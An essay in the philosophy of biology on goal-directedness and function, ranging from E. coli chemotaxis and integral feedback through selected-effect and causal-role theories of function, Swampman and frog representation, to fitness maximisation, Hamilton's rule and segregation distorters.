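The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. When it meets more and more of an attractant (a chemical that it tends to move towards), it tumbles less often. Runs towards the source therefore last longer, and over many runs the bacterium drifts towards it.

For this to work, tumbling has to depend on whether the concentration is rising, rather than on how high it is. Otherwise, a bacterium in a rich spot would hardly ever tumble, whichever way it was swimming. A sudden rise in attractant suppresses tumbling for some minutes, and then the tumbling rate returns to its old value, although the attractant is still there. Biologists call this exact or perfect adaptation, and early models could reproduce it only if the cell's reaction rates had precisely the right values.

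*Robustness in simple biochemical networks* (Barkai and Leibler, 1997) proposed a mechanism that does not need such fine-tuning. The cell's receptors switch between an active state, which promotes tumbling, and an inactive one. Attractant makes the active state less likely, while small chemical tags called methyl groups make it more likely. The enzyme CheR adds these tags at a steady rate, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them only from active receptors.

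When attractant arrives, receptor activity drops and the bacterium tumbles less. CheB now has fewer active receptors to work on, so tags accumulate. The tags raise the activity again until CheB removes them as fast as CheR adds them. In a simplified version of the model, where A is the receptor activity,

rate of change of tags = V_R − V_B × A/(K_b + A)

Here V_R and V_B are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and K_b is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. The amount of attractant does not appear in the equation. The tags stop changing only when

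A = K_b × V_R/(V_B − V_R)

so the activity returns to this value at any steady concentration of attractant. With V_R = 1, V_B = 3 and K_b = 2, for example, it always returns to 1. If the cell makes more CheR and V_R rises to 2, the activity settles at 4 instead, and it will return to 4 just as reliably. In their fuller model, Barkai and Leibler randomly doubled or halved all the biochemical parameters at once, and more than 80 per cent of the altered versions still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation.

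Barkai and Leibler then joined Uri Alon and Michael Surette to test the idea in living cells. They engineered *E. coli* to make different amounts of CheR, over a roughly hundredfold range, up to about fifty times the normal level. They then added a large dose of the attractant aspartate and used computer analysis of video to measure how often the cells tumbled. As CheR rose from 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, the time the cells took to adapt fell from 23 minutes to about one, and their resting rate of tumbling roughly tripled. But at every level of CheR, the cells returned to the tumbling rate of unstimulated cells with the same amount of CheR, to within experimental error.

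The result held for other proteins too. The team varied CheB from 0.4 to 12 times its normal level, cut the messenger protein CheY to a fifth, removed another protein, CheZ, and raised a group of the network's proteins about fivefold. Adaptation remained exact within measurement error, which was more than 10 per cent for some of these strains. But cells without the enzyme CheR did not tumble and could not adapt.

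Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that the Barkai–Leibler model has integral control built into its structure. They also argued that any system that adapts perfectly and robustly must have some form of integral control. If they are right, the bacterium is more than loosely similar to the thermostat. As *Biochemical integral feedback control* (2025) describes it, the bacterium adds up the difference between its current tendency to tumble and a set point over time, and the methyl groups on its receptors store the total. These methyl groups correspond to the level of heating in the thermostat.

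However, the loop keeps receptor activity steady whether or not the bacterium is near food. An adapted bacterium tumbles at the same rate in a uniformly rich broth as in a uniformly poor one, and in neither does the loop have an error to correct. The bacterium reaches food through a second, outer loop: swimming changes the concentration it meets, which changes how it swims. The inner loop makes the outer one work well. Mutants that adapt only partially are poor at climbing gradients even if their resting rate of tumbling is nearly normal, whereas mutants with an unusual rate but normal adaptation climb about as well as ordinary cells. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) adds that because a bacterium's own movement affects what it senses next, its receptors may operate away from their resting state while it navigates, so exact adaptation in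 still conditions only partly explains how it finds its way.

### Missing targets and rival targets

In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two objections to accounts of this kind. The first is that the goal may be missing. The 1943 definition requires a correlation with "another object or event", but a torpedo can search an empty sea, and a prospector can dig where there is no gold. The behaviour then has nothing to be correlated with, and no signal from the target to correct it.

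One reply is that the torpedo *would* steer towards a ship if there were one within range. Another is that the target is inside the system. If someone sets a thermostat to 30 degrees and the heater can manage only 25, the room never reaches 30 degrees, but the setting exists and explains why the heater keeps running. This reply works well when the target is a value of something the system measures. It works less well for the prospector, because nothing in his head measures gold in the way that a strip of metal registers temperature. Something in him has to stand for gold, so the explanation now relies on the idea of representation.

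Scheffler's second objection is that the same behaviour fits several goals. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees also keeps its metal strip bent at a certain angle and keeps a cat in the room comfortable. All three states persist through changes in the weather, so we can't tell from persistence and plasticity which one is the goal.

An experiment can separate them. If the cat leaves, the heating carries on, which rules out the cat's comfort. But if someone holds a candle near the strip, the heating goes off and the room grows cold, while the strip stays bent. On this evidence, the thermostat's goal is the angle of the strip, and a warm room is only the usual result. The result is similar for bacteria. In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food and ignores others that it readily consumes. Intervening on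 the system tends to pick out a single goal, but that goal is the state of a sensor, not the warm room or the food that most people have in mind. To call the warm room or the food the real goal, we have to appeal to something outside the loop, such as the engineer's intentions or the bacterium's evolutionary history.

### The pendulum

A pendulum raises the opposite problem, because it shows both marks of a goal but seems not to have one. It settles at its lowest point as the ball settles in the bowl, and Sommerhoff and Nagel did not want to count such things as goal-directed.

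The 1943 classification excludes the pendulum at the first step. Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour active only if the object itself supplies the energy, and a pendulum gets its energy from whoever lifts it. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls energy that remains outside it. A vulture gliding down to a carcass would then have no purpose, so the energy test excludes too much.

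Nagel gave a better answer, arguing that the disturbance and the compensation in a goal-directed system must be independent. Without the mechanism that links them, either could take any value regardless of the other. If someone cuts a thermostat's wire, for example, the heater may run on a hot day or stay off on a cold one. A pendulum does not meet this condition, because the pull back towards the centre follows from its position and weight by the law of gravity, with no separate mechanism that could be removed.

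Critics reply that this depends on how one describes the two systems. While the thermostat is working, the heating depends on the temperature as strictly as the pendulum's pull depends on its position. A change in gravity would also alter the pull without moving the pendulum. Still, Nagel's test identifies a real physical difference, because the link between error and correction is a separate part of the thermostat, which can break while everything else still works. The bacterium has such a part too, since removing CheR abolishes adaptation without killing the cell.

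### Guidance from a surrounding field

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, thinks that theories of feedback are wrong about where guidance comes from. He and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock propose that a goal-directed thing is directed by a larger physical structure around it, which they call a field. A nutrient spreading through a pond forms a field that directs a bacterium, and the sound from a ship forms a field that directs a torpedo. Because a field extends over a large area, it can direct a thing from many starting points (plasticity) and direct it again after something knocks it off course (persistence). Babcock and McShea see plasticity and persistence as symptoms of goal-directedness rather than its definition.

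They insist that the guidance is always external. A bacterium needs receptors and a flagellum, the rotating filament that drives it, but nothing inside it contains information about which way the food is. Without the gradient it is "blind, directionless".

Field theory also deals with some of the older problems. McShea points out that it doesn't require a future goal to act on the present, because the field already surrounds the thing it directs. A torpedo will chase a decoy that sounds like a ship, even with no ship present, because the sound field is there. Babcock and McShea explain competing goals as overlapping fields, as when a river carries a beach ball one way and the wind blows it another. McShea also treats human wants as fields, although he calls this part speculative. On this view, when a man sets out to post a letter but stops to pick up his newspaper, takes a phone call and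 drives round a closed road, his want is a large, slowly changing brain state that keeps directing his smaller thoughts and movements throughout.

One objection is that "field" covers too much. Babcock and McShea apply the word to chemical gradients, orchestral music and advertising campaigns. They expect readers to take it for a metaphor, and answer that each of these is a physical structure, spread out in space and time, with measurable effects on the things inside it. This shows that fields are real, but not that they have enough in common to explain goals. Babcock and McShea also count gravity as a field that directs bodies towards a centre, and they accept that some purely physical systems are goal-directed. So the pendulum is more a very simple case of goal-directedness than a counterexample. McShea does require a goal-directed thing to be free enough to wander off course and guided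 enough to return, but a pendulum that someone pushes arguably meets that condition.

The bacterium is also a difficult case for the claim that guidance is external. Normal *E. coli* and cells without CheR can swim in the same gradient, but only the normal cells can follow it. *E. coli* also swims up gradients of some chemicals and down gradients of others, and the shape of the gradient doesn't determine which. As Babcock and McShea say, the field supplies the information about where the concentration is higher. But the bacterium's own machinery determines whether it swims toward the higher concentration or away from it, and setting that direction is a large part of having a goal.

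### Where the set point comes from

Feedback defines an error as the difference between the measured value and the set point, but it provides no standard for judging the set point itself. If a child turns the thermostat to 35 degrees, the loop will hold the room at 35 just as well. Bacteria with extra CheR likewise adapt by returning exactly to a tumbling rate that differs from the normal one, and nothing in the loop makes the normal rate correct.

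Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues more broadly that the 1943 paper models organisms on artefacts and so leaves out the agent that has the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because seeking a target is part of how it works. But its makers chose the target, so its purpose is extrinsic in the sense that matters to Nahas. In his view, we can't explain the purposes of organisms by comparing them with machines, because a machine has a purpose only if some agent already had one. This criticism is fair for the torpedo but less clearly right for the bacterium, whose set point depends on how much of each enzyme it makes. No agent chose those amounts, but the bacterium inherited the enzyme genes from ancestors that survived and reproduced.

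## Does natural selection give living things purposes?

Many philosophers think that a history of survival and reproduction, like the bacterium's, can give a part of a living thing a purpose, and that the part is defective if it cannot fulfil that purpose. Natural selection would then set the standard for how the part should work, a role people once credited to a designer.

### Wright's two clauses

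In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright published an analysis of functions that, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, decisively re-oriented the debate. As Tugby sets it out, the function of X is Z when

(a) X is there because X does Z, and

(b) X does Z as a result of being there.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both result from the heart being there, so both satisfy clause (b). Only pumping satisfies clause (a), since animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because they thump. The analysis also works for artefacts such as chairs, which people make because they are comfortable to sit on.

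Clause (a) seems to let a later effect explain its own cause, which is the old puzzle about ends. The usual solution is to distinguish a particular heart from hearts in general. A particular heart exists because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and produce offspring that inherited hearts. The heart's own pumping doesn't explain why it exists, so every cause still comes before its effect.

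The philosopher Justin Garson uses the example of zebra stripes. According to the leading theory, they deter biting flies, because tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one zebra in a hundred once had stripes, that foals took after their parents, and that striped zebras left 10 per cent more offspring because flies bothered them less. After n generations, the ratio of striped to plain zebras would be

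(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

which for n = 100 is about 139 to 1. The calculation uses only what stripes did in the past. If every biting fly died tonight, it would still be true that zebras have stripes because stripes deterred flies.

The same reasoning distinguishes the heart's pumping from its thumping. Hearts that pumped also thumped, so both traits became common, but only the pumping helped animals survive. An animal would have done just as well with a heart that pumped silently, but would have died if its heart had thumped without pumping.

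Others introduced the historical reading of clause (a) to repair Wright's analysis. Wright himself denied that "because X does Z" means "because things like X have done Z in the past". The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989) objects in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that he never explained how a fact about the present could cause something to exist in the present.

### How a broken heart keeps its function

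Millikan uses the term "proper function". Roughly, a thing has the proper function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and exists partly because they did. A thing can also get a proper function from whatever produced it. A can opener of an entirely new design copies no earlier can opener, but on her account it gets its function from its designer's intention, which itself had a purpose. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* gives a simpler definition for biology, in which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

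Both versions allow for malfunction. Garson explains that a trait's history determines whether it has a function, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that did. This ancestry, which healthy and diseased hearts share, provides the standard for malfunction that physical laws don't.

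Millikan argues that neither resemblance nor typical behaviour can supply the standard. Resemblance to working can openers can't be what makes a broken one a can opener. A piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and nobody could list the features that every broken can opener must share with some working one. Nor can a thing's function be whatever things of its kind typically do, because a mating display is for attracting mates even if most performances fail to attract one.

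Millikan's best argument is that we can't say what a mouse tends to do without mentioning the conditions in which the behaviour of earlier mice helped them to survive. A mouse tends to run from cats, but not if it is under water or short of oxygen, so anyone who describes its tendencies has to assume normal conditions. These can't be the average conditions in the universe, which is mostly cold, empty space. They can't be the average conditions for mice either, because sending every mouse but one into outer space would then change what is normal for the mouse left behind, and its main tendency under "normal" conditions would be to explode. Nor can they be the conditions in which a mouse would do best, because those include having no cats to run from.

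This is also a problem for definitions of goal-directedness based on persistence and plasticity. Any system will fail to return to its path if the disturbance is large enough, so these definitions need to specify which disturbances count. For a mouse, the most natural answer is the kind that mice have long had to cope with.

### Functions without history

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that when scientists give a part's function, they are explaining how a larger system does something. In his view, the function has nothing to do with why the part is there. A factory's assembly line can build a product because each worker or machine can do one simple task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker's function is the task that helps explain what the whole line can do. Likewise, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the circulatory system carries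 food, oxygen and waste.

On this account, an anatomist does not need to know about evolution. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive, she would still explain their flight by the functions of their wing parts.

The thumping noise is harder for Cummins to exclude. The circulatory system has the capacity to make a throbbing sound, and the heart contributes the throb. Cummins answers that an analysis is worth giving only when the parts do something simpler than the whole does, and different in kind, so that the way they are organised helps to explain what the whole does. The heart's throb hardly explains the system's throb, because the two are so alike. He admits that this makes functions a matter of degree. Tugby thinks that the theory still counts too many things as functions, since mist helps to make rainbows and rocks help to widen river deltas, but scientists do not call these functions.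 Millikan gives the example of a cloud, which functions as a rain-maker in the water cycle but has no purpose.

Cummins also argues that natural selection cannot explain why an organism has the parts it has. For example, single-celled freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water. A given protozoan has this sac because its genes specify one, and the mutations that produced those genes occurred whether or not the sac was useful. Selection then removed organisms with worse genes. In Cummins's view, selection explains why protozoans with vacuoles still exist, but not why any of them has a vacuole.

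Garson's claim is weaker than the one Cummins rejects. He says a trait's function helps explain why the trait is present in a population at all, not why a particular individual has it. A complex organ also takes many mutations to evolve. The later ones can improve an eye only in animals that already have the earlier ones, and selection made such animals common. Cummins's argument is therefore convincing for a single mutation, but much less so for an eye.

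Many philosophers now accept both notions of function. Garson, following Neander, distinguishes a minimal sense, which covers any activity that a structure makes possible, from the proper sense, which allows for malfunction. In the minimal sense, we can say that a crushed kneecap has changed shape and that the knee no longer extends, but not that the kneecap is malfunctioning. Calling it an injury requires the proper sense, which a theory of purpose also needs.

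### Swampman

The best-known objection to historical theories uses a thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance the molecules there form an exact duplicate of a living man, called Swampman. Swampman has an organ that pumps blood, but because it was not copied from earlier hearts, it has no function on Millikan's theory. If a blockage stops it next week, it has not malfunctioned. A cardiologist would find this hard to believe, since she would see the same blockage as in any other patient and treat it the same way.

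Millikan accepts the result and compares Swampman's heart to fool's gold. Fool's gold can deceive people who know what "gold" means, because it has the marks of gold without its underlying nature. She adds that nothing nearly as complex as Swampman has ever existed without a history of selection. His kind of organisation is therefore a reliable sign of purpose, as red litmus paper is of acid, but it isn't what purpose consists in.

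Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, replaces Swampman with a case he expects to happen, in which biologists build a living cell from non-living molecules. One part of the cell turns nutrients into the energy it needs for growth and repair, and the cell would die without that part. The cell has no ancestors, yet the part seems to have a function. An obvious explanation is that the biologists gave it one, as a watchmaker gives a function to a spring. To remove that intention from the case, Nguyen imagines a biologist, Alice, who hits her head and afterwards confuses the part that supplies energy with the part that stores information. She then builds an exact duplicate of the first cell. She did not intend the part to supply energy, but the cell depends on it just as much.

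If Nguyen is right about the future, Millikan can't rely on such cases never arising. But Nguyen's argument still depends on the intuition that whatever keeps a cell alive has a function. A selectionist can say that the part is merely useful to Alice's cell, and that similar parts will acquire functions once the cell has descendants that survive because of them. The choice between these views depends on whether helping to keep a living thing alive is enough by itself to give a part a purpose, and examples of duplicates alone can't settle that.

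### New uses and old leftovers

The same problem arises in real organisms whenever a useful trait first appears. The first animal with a light-sensitive patch of skin may have escaped a predator because of it, but no earlier patch had helped an animal, so on a historical theory the patch was not yet for detecting light. Selectionists generally accept this, and it is easier to accept than the same conclusion about Swampman, because the patch really was an accident. It is less clear when the patch acquires a function. Buller's *Etiological theories* gives a standard formulation that requires selection for a trait over alternatives, under which the patch acquires its function only once animals with patches have begun to outbreed those without.

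Old traits can also take on new uses. Sea turtles dig nests with their flippers, and Tugby repeats the philosopher Christopher Boorse's point that digging is surely a function of the flippers even if they evolved for something else. A selectionist can answer that turtles that dug badly probably left fewer hatchlings, so selection has since helped to keep flippers fit for digging. This answer works for turtles, which have been digging for a long time, but not for a use that is new in this generation. Tugby thinks that the mere possibility of a function without selection shows that the selectionist theory cannot cover every case.

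Vestigial traits pose the reverse problem. Some fish that live in darkness still have eyes, inherited from ancestors that used them to see. If history fixed a function for ever, these eyes would all be malfunctioning. Selectionists such as Garson avoid this result by counting only what selection has favoured *recently*. On this view, the eyes gradually ceased to be for seeing after the fish moved into the dark, where sight no longer made any difference to them. This leaves the theory somewhat vague, because nobody can say exactly how recent the selection must be.

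It is also doubtful that selection is always enough to confer purpose. Nguyen describes an example by the philosopher Mark Bedau in which a population of crystals undergoes natural selection in a world with no life. Some crystals leave more copies than others because they are harder to break or quicker to form, but it would be strange to say that anything there has a purpose. Restricting functions to parts of living things gives the right answer, but leaves it unclear why life should matter if selection confers purpose.

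The problem gets worse if selection does not require copying. Garson thinks that brain cells acquire functions by outlasting other brain cells, and that behaviours acquire them through trial and error, as when a baby learns that a piercing cry brings its father. If so, the training of machines might also count as selection. But on a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, and nobody thinks that their hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson cannot exclude the rocks by requiring copying, and instead proposes requiring that the items compete within a population.

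### What did Harvey know?

Harvey described circulating blood as the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so he cannot have meant that natural selection favoured hearts for circulating blood. Several philosophers, including Wright and Boorse, therefore objected that a function can't be a selected effect.

Millikan answers that she is not trying to capture what people have in mind when they talk about functions. People who talked about water were talking about H₂O long before chemists discovered its composition. In the same way, Harvey could recognise a function without knowing what functions are. Neander disagrees with her about method. She thinks the meaning of the word "function" does matter, but that the relevant meaning is the one modern biologists use. Amundson and Lauder's *Function without purpose* quotes Neander's view that biologists need only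 implicitly understand a trait's proper function as the effect for which selection favoured it.

Either answer defeats the objection, but Neander's seems to imply that Harvey and a modern cardiologist mean different things when they appear to agree about the heart. Millikan's avoids this by assuming that functions share a single underlying nature, as samples of gold do. She concedes that functions might have been mixed, like jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Her claim that they are not mixed is a conjecture that depends on how well the theory fits the cases, and the crystals and turtles count against it to some extent.

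### What is the frog after?

A frog snaps at passing flies, but it will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. Some state inside the frog links what it sees to the movement of its tongue. Bergman lists three things this state might represent: a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving thing. If the state represents food, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet, but if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, the frog is right about the pellet and gets no benefit from it.

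Many philosophers think that what a state represents depends on its function or on the function of the system that uses it. But natural selection does not seem to settle whether a frog snapping at a fly represents it as a fly, as food, or as a small, dark, moving thing. Nearly all the small, dark, moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies, and the flies were food, so selection seems to have favoured catching all three equally. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces this objection to the philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1990 and reports a consensus that none of the many replies is convincing.

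The test that separated pumping from thumping helps a little. Snapping at flies would not have helped the frog's ancestors if the flies had been poisonous, and snapping at edible beetles of the same size would have helped just as much. What mattered was that the flies were food, not that they were flies, which suggests that the frog's state represents food. But the frog's tongue was triggered by how the flies looked, and Neander's later theory starts from there. As Collier reports it in *Seeing Past Causes*, the theory holds that a simple perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. The frog's state would then represent something small, dark and moving, so a frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

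Experiments on *E. coli* led to a similar choice between the food it reaches and the chemical its sensors detect. Evolutionary history rules out some candidates, but it doesn't decide between what triggers a behaviour and what makes it worthwhile, as it was supposed to. This is a more serious problem for theories of representation than for theories of function. The function of a frog's snapping is to feed it, so snapping at a pellet is a failure whatever the frog's inner state represents.

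### From function to goal

A trait can have a selected function without having a goal. A zebra's stripes are for deterring flies, but they do this just by being there, and they would not change if flies came to like them. The heart is active, but it isn't seeking anything either. If an artery is blocked, the heart doesn't look for another route. It does speed up when the animal runs, but that is because nerves and hormones adjust it to the body's needs, and if this adjustment has a goal, the goal belongs to the body.

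The bacterium has both. The selected function of its steering machinery is to bring it to food, which the machinery does by adjusting the bacterium's movements as conditions change. A history of selection also gives a feedback loop a reason why its target is the correct one, which the loop alone lacks. The normal amount of enzyme is the right amount because ancestors with roughly that amount found food and reproduced. It doesn't follow that the bacterium is aiming to reproduce.

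Tugby finds the selectionist theory too narrow and Cummins's too broad, so he ties a part's function to a goal of its system. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions*, name Boorse as an earlier advocate of such "goal theories". Tugby's proposal gives the answers most people want. Flippers have a function because they help turtles to reproduce, whatever they first evolved for. Swampman's heart has one because it helps to keep him alive, and mist has none because it has no goal to contribute to.

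A goal theory of function works only if we can define a goal without mentioning functions. The philosopher Carl Hempel tied a part's function to the "proper working order" of the organism, and Cummins objects that this is circular, because to be in working order is to perform one's functions. Defining goals by feedback avoids the circularity but brings back the problems of pendulums and rival targets. A goal theory also has trouble with a stopped heart, which contributes to no goal. One can reply that hearts in general contribute to one, but then we must explain what makes the stopped one a heart, and the obvious candidate is its ancestry.

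Millikan holds the opposite view. She regards feedback and flexible behaviour as signs of purpose, but thinks that purposes themselves, including conscious intentions, depend on proper functions. Her view implies that a swamp duplicate of the woman who walks to the shop for milk would not be trying to do anything, even if the duplicate set out, walked round a closed road and turned back when she found the shop shut.

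Millikan thinks that people resist this because they believe their own intentions are fully present to consciousness, and facts about evolution are not. She cites other philosophers, including Hilary Putnam, who argue that what a person means by a word can depend on things outside her head, and she thinks history could be one of those things. This argument shows that her view is possible, but it is a weak reason to deny that the duplicate wanted milk. It is easier to believe that a stopped heart needs a history to count as defective than that a person needs one to look for something. If both impressions are right, functions and goals have different sources, and Tugby and Millikan are both wrong to derive one from the other.

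## Does evolution have a goal, and do organisms aim at fitness?

Three claims about goals in evolution are easy to confuse: that evolution is headed somewhere, that natural selection maximises something, and that organisms behave as if they were maximising their fitness, which roughly means their success in leaving offspring. Any of these could be true without the others. The confusion can arise when someone accepts that natural selection explains why hearts are for pumping, then concludes that everything in an animal is for leaving descendants, and perhaps that evolution as a whole has an aim.

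### Is evolution headed anywhere?

Around 1900, many biologists believed that an inner drive pushed each lineage in a fixed direction, a view called orthogenesis. A favourite example was the Irish elk, whose antlers had supposedly kept growing larger over generations until they drove the species extinct. Nobody found such a drive, and better fossil collections showed that the horse's ancestry, once drawn as a straight line from small to large, had many side branches. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that bacteria can acquire resistance to a virus before they are exposed to it. Most of their separate cultures contained few resistant cells and some contained a great many, as expected if the mutations arose by chance, some early in a culture's growth and some late. If the virus had caused the resistance, the numbers would have varied much less between cultures.

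Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently. Such convergence suggests that there are only a few good ways to form an image, but neither lineage was heading for an eye before it had one. The maximum complexity of organisms has also increased over billions of years. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that this could happen without any drive towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so even aimless change would eventually produce some more complex forms. Most organisms are still microbes, and some lineages have become simpler, such as tapeworms, which have lost the gut their ancestors had.

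Evolution itself therefore seems to have no goal. But as Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, this is compatible with its products having goals.

### Does selection maximise anything?

The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured a population as climbing a landscape in which height is average fitness. In some simple models, selection on a single gene does raise average fitness until it reaches a peak. Even in those models, the highest average need not be the best outcome for each individual. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with none 0.9, and people with two 0.1. Selection then brings the sickle-cell version to a tenth of all copies of the gene in the population. Average fitness is then 0.91, and any change in the gene's frequency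 would lower it. Yet only 18 per cent of people have one copy, while 81 per cent have none and are vulnerable to malaria, and 1 per cent have two and develop anaemia.

Selection can also lower average fitness. Suppose that each tree in a forest of short trees leaves 10 seedlings. A single tall tree among them would leave 12, because it catches more light. When every tree is tall, each leaves only 8, because growing a tall trunk uses energy and no longer brings extra light, but a short tree in their shade would leave 5. If the numbers change steadily between these extremes, tall trees always do better than short ones, so tallness spreads, and the average falls from 10 to 8. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar argues that when a trait's value depends on how common it is, selection typically fails to maximise average fitness and probably maximises nothing closely related to it.

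Birch's *Fitness maximization* describes another problem, which P. A. P. Moran found in 1964 in a two-gene model. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helps a parent may harm the offspring that inherits it alongside different genes. Average fitness can then fall even when selection is the only process changing the population.

Natural selection can lower a population's average fitness, although R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection seems to rule this out. According to the theorem, the rate of change in average fitness due to changing gene frequencies equals a variance, which can't be negative. But the theorem covers only the change that would occur if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed fixed. Selection usually changes those effects as it changes gene frequencies, so the total change can be negative.

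Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, suggests looking for principles of fitness maximization that hold under stated conditions instead of a universal one. One could then check whether a particular trait evolved under those conditions. Even where average fitness rises, the population no more has a goal than a ball does when it loses energy and settles at the bottom of a bowl.

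### Treating an organism as an agent

In the forest of tall trees, each tree does as well as it can given its neighbours' height. Biologists often describe individual organisms this way, as if they were choosing the best available strategy. They say, for instance, that female rats kill malformed pups because they know the pups won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them, or that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead.

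Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology report facts, reflect a human bias or serve as useful fictions, and his answer differs between areas of biology. He doubts that everything biologists have called goal-directed has much in common, since knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog does not help to explain how a salmon finds its home stream. He thinks some animals probably act on inner representations of a goal. But he takes an evolutionary biologist's statement about what a honeybee wants as a metaphor for the function of the bee's behaviour.

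Okasha still thinks the metaphor is useful because it attributes wants to the whole organism, whereas functions belong to individual traits. An organism resembles an agent only if its traits evolved because they contribute to the single overall goal of enhancing its fitness. He calls this condition "unity of purpose" and compares it with the unity of a person, whose goals must mostly fit together and whose actions must mostly further them if we are to say what she is trying to do.

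None of this makes natural selection an agent. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks that treating evolved organisms as agents is well justified, but that treating selection itself as one often leads to confusion.

### What organisms appear to maximise

A sterile worker termite can't be maximising her own offspring. In 1964, William Hamilton proposed that organisms should instead appear to maximise their inclusive fitness, which also counts their effects on relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a behaviour when

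rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the behaviour costs the actor, b is the number of extra offspring it gives the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings, r is a half. A bird that gives up one chick so that its sister can raise three more therefore gains 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. If it did the same for a cousin, for whom r is an eighth, it would lose 0.625.

To calculate an individual's inclusive fitness, Hamilton started with the offspring it produces, removed the effects of its social environment, and then added its effects on others, weighted by relatedness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, explain that removing the effects of the social environment prevents double counting. Suppose altruism among full siblings reduces the altruist's offspring by 2 and increases its siblings' offspring by 3. If we count both the help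 an altruist gives and the help it receives from its equally altruistic siblings, its net gain appears to be 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1. The correct figure is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so altruism declines.

Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, add that an organism can't control how much help others give it, so it couldn't appear to maximise its total number of offspring by adjusting its own behaviour. Inclusive fitness, however, depends on what the organism does. It is also practical to study, because biologists can test its predictions without knowing which genes underlie a behaviour.

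Alan Grafen has tried to justify the assumption that organisms maximise fitness by proving links between changes in gene frequency and the best choice of behaviour. Birch argues that the proofs show less than they seem to, because they depend on an unusual definition of equilibrium. A population in which everyone carried exactly one sickle-cell gene would count as being in equilibrium, although selection would start to change it as soon as children with two copies or none were born. Birch thinks the assumption is useful for generating hypotheses but may be wrong, so biologists must check its results against the genetics.

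The main mathematical objection is that inclusive fitness requires us to divide offspring among the individuals whose behaviour caused them. This works if the effects of different individuals simply add up, but often they don't. If two hunters together catch more than twice what each would catch alone, it is unclear which of them caused the surplus.

The problem is more pressing for a termite queen, who cannot reproduce without workers. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues argue that all her offspring must then count towards the workers' inclusive fitness, which leaves the queen with none and wrongly implies that selection would never favour becoming a queen. Wild and West reply that Hamilton meant to remove only the effects of neighbours who differ from the population average. They imagine the queen and a worker swapping roles. If either could produce f offspring with the other's help, the queen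 would lose f and gain only rf, so she does better as a queen. This resolves the termite puzzle but doesn't settle who caused the hunters' surplus. Wild and West divide such surpluses equally, which they justify for cases where selection is weak.

Weak selection makes the objection less serious. Suppose that two helpers each multiply a chick's chance of survival. If each doubles it, together they quadruple it, whereas adding their separate effects would only triple it. But if each raises it by 1 per cent, together they raise it by 2.01 per cent, which is very close to the sum of 2 per cent. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, accepts that the critics are right about the mathematics, but argues that the assumptions hold approximately for a kind of weak selection that Hamilton thought built complex adaptations. Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their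 inclusive fitness?*, likewise show mathematically that individuals do not maximise inclusive fitness in general, but appear to do so, to a first approximation, when selection is weak.

### A gene that harms its carrier

Grafen's proofs also assume that meiosis, the cell division that makes sperm and eggs, is fair, so that each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of reaching a given offspring. Some genes, called segregation distorters, break this rule. Consider an invented distorter that its carriers pass on to 95 per cent of their offspring instead of half, but that costs them 30 per cent of their fertility. In a population of steady size, an ordinary parent has two offspring on average. While the distorter is rare, almost every carrier has one copy and a mate without it, so the number of copies changes each generation by a factor of

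2 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 1.33

After ten generations, there would be about 17 times as many copies, although every carrier has fewer offspring than it would without the gene. If a gene reduced the number of offspring by the same proportion but was inherited by only half of them, its copies would change by a factor of 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7 each generation, and it would soon disappear.

Okasha describes a real distorter, a variant of the X chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that carries "sperm killer" genes. Males with it produce no Y-carrying sperm and far fewer viable sperm overall. Unlike the males' courtship, which evolved because it helped flies to reproduce, this loss of sperm evolved because it helped the X chromosome to spread. A biologist who assumed that everything in the fly served the fly's own reproduction would not understand the loss.

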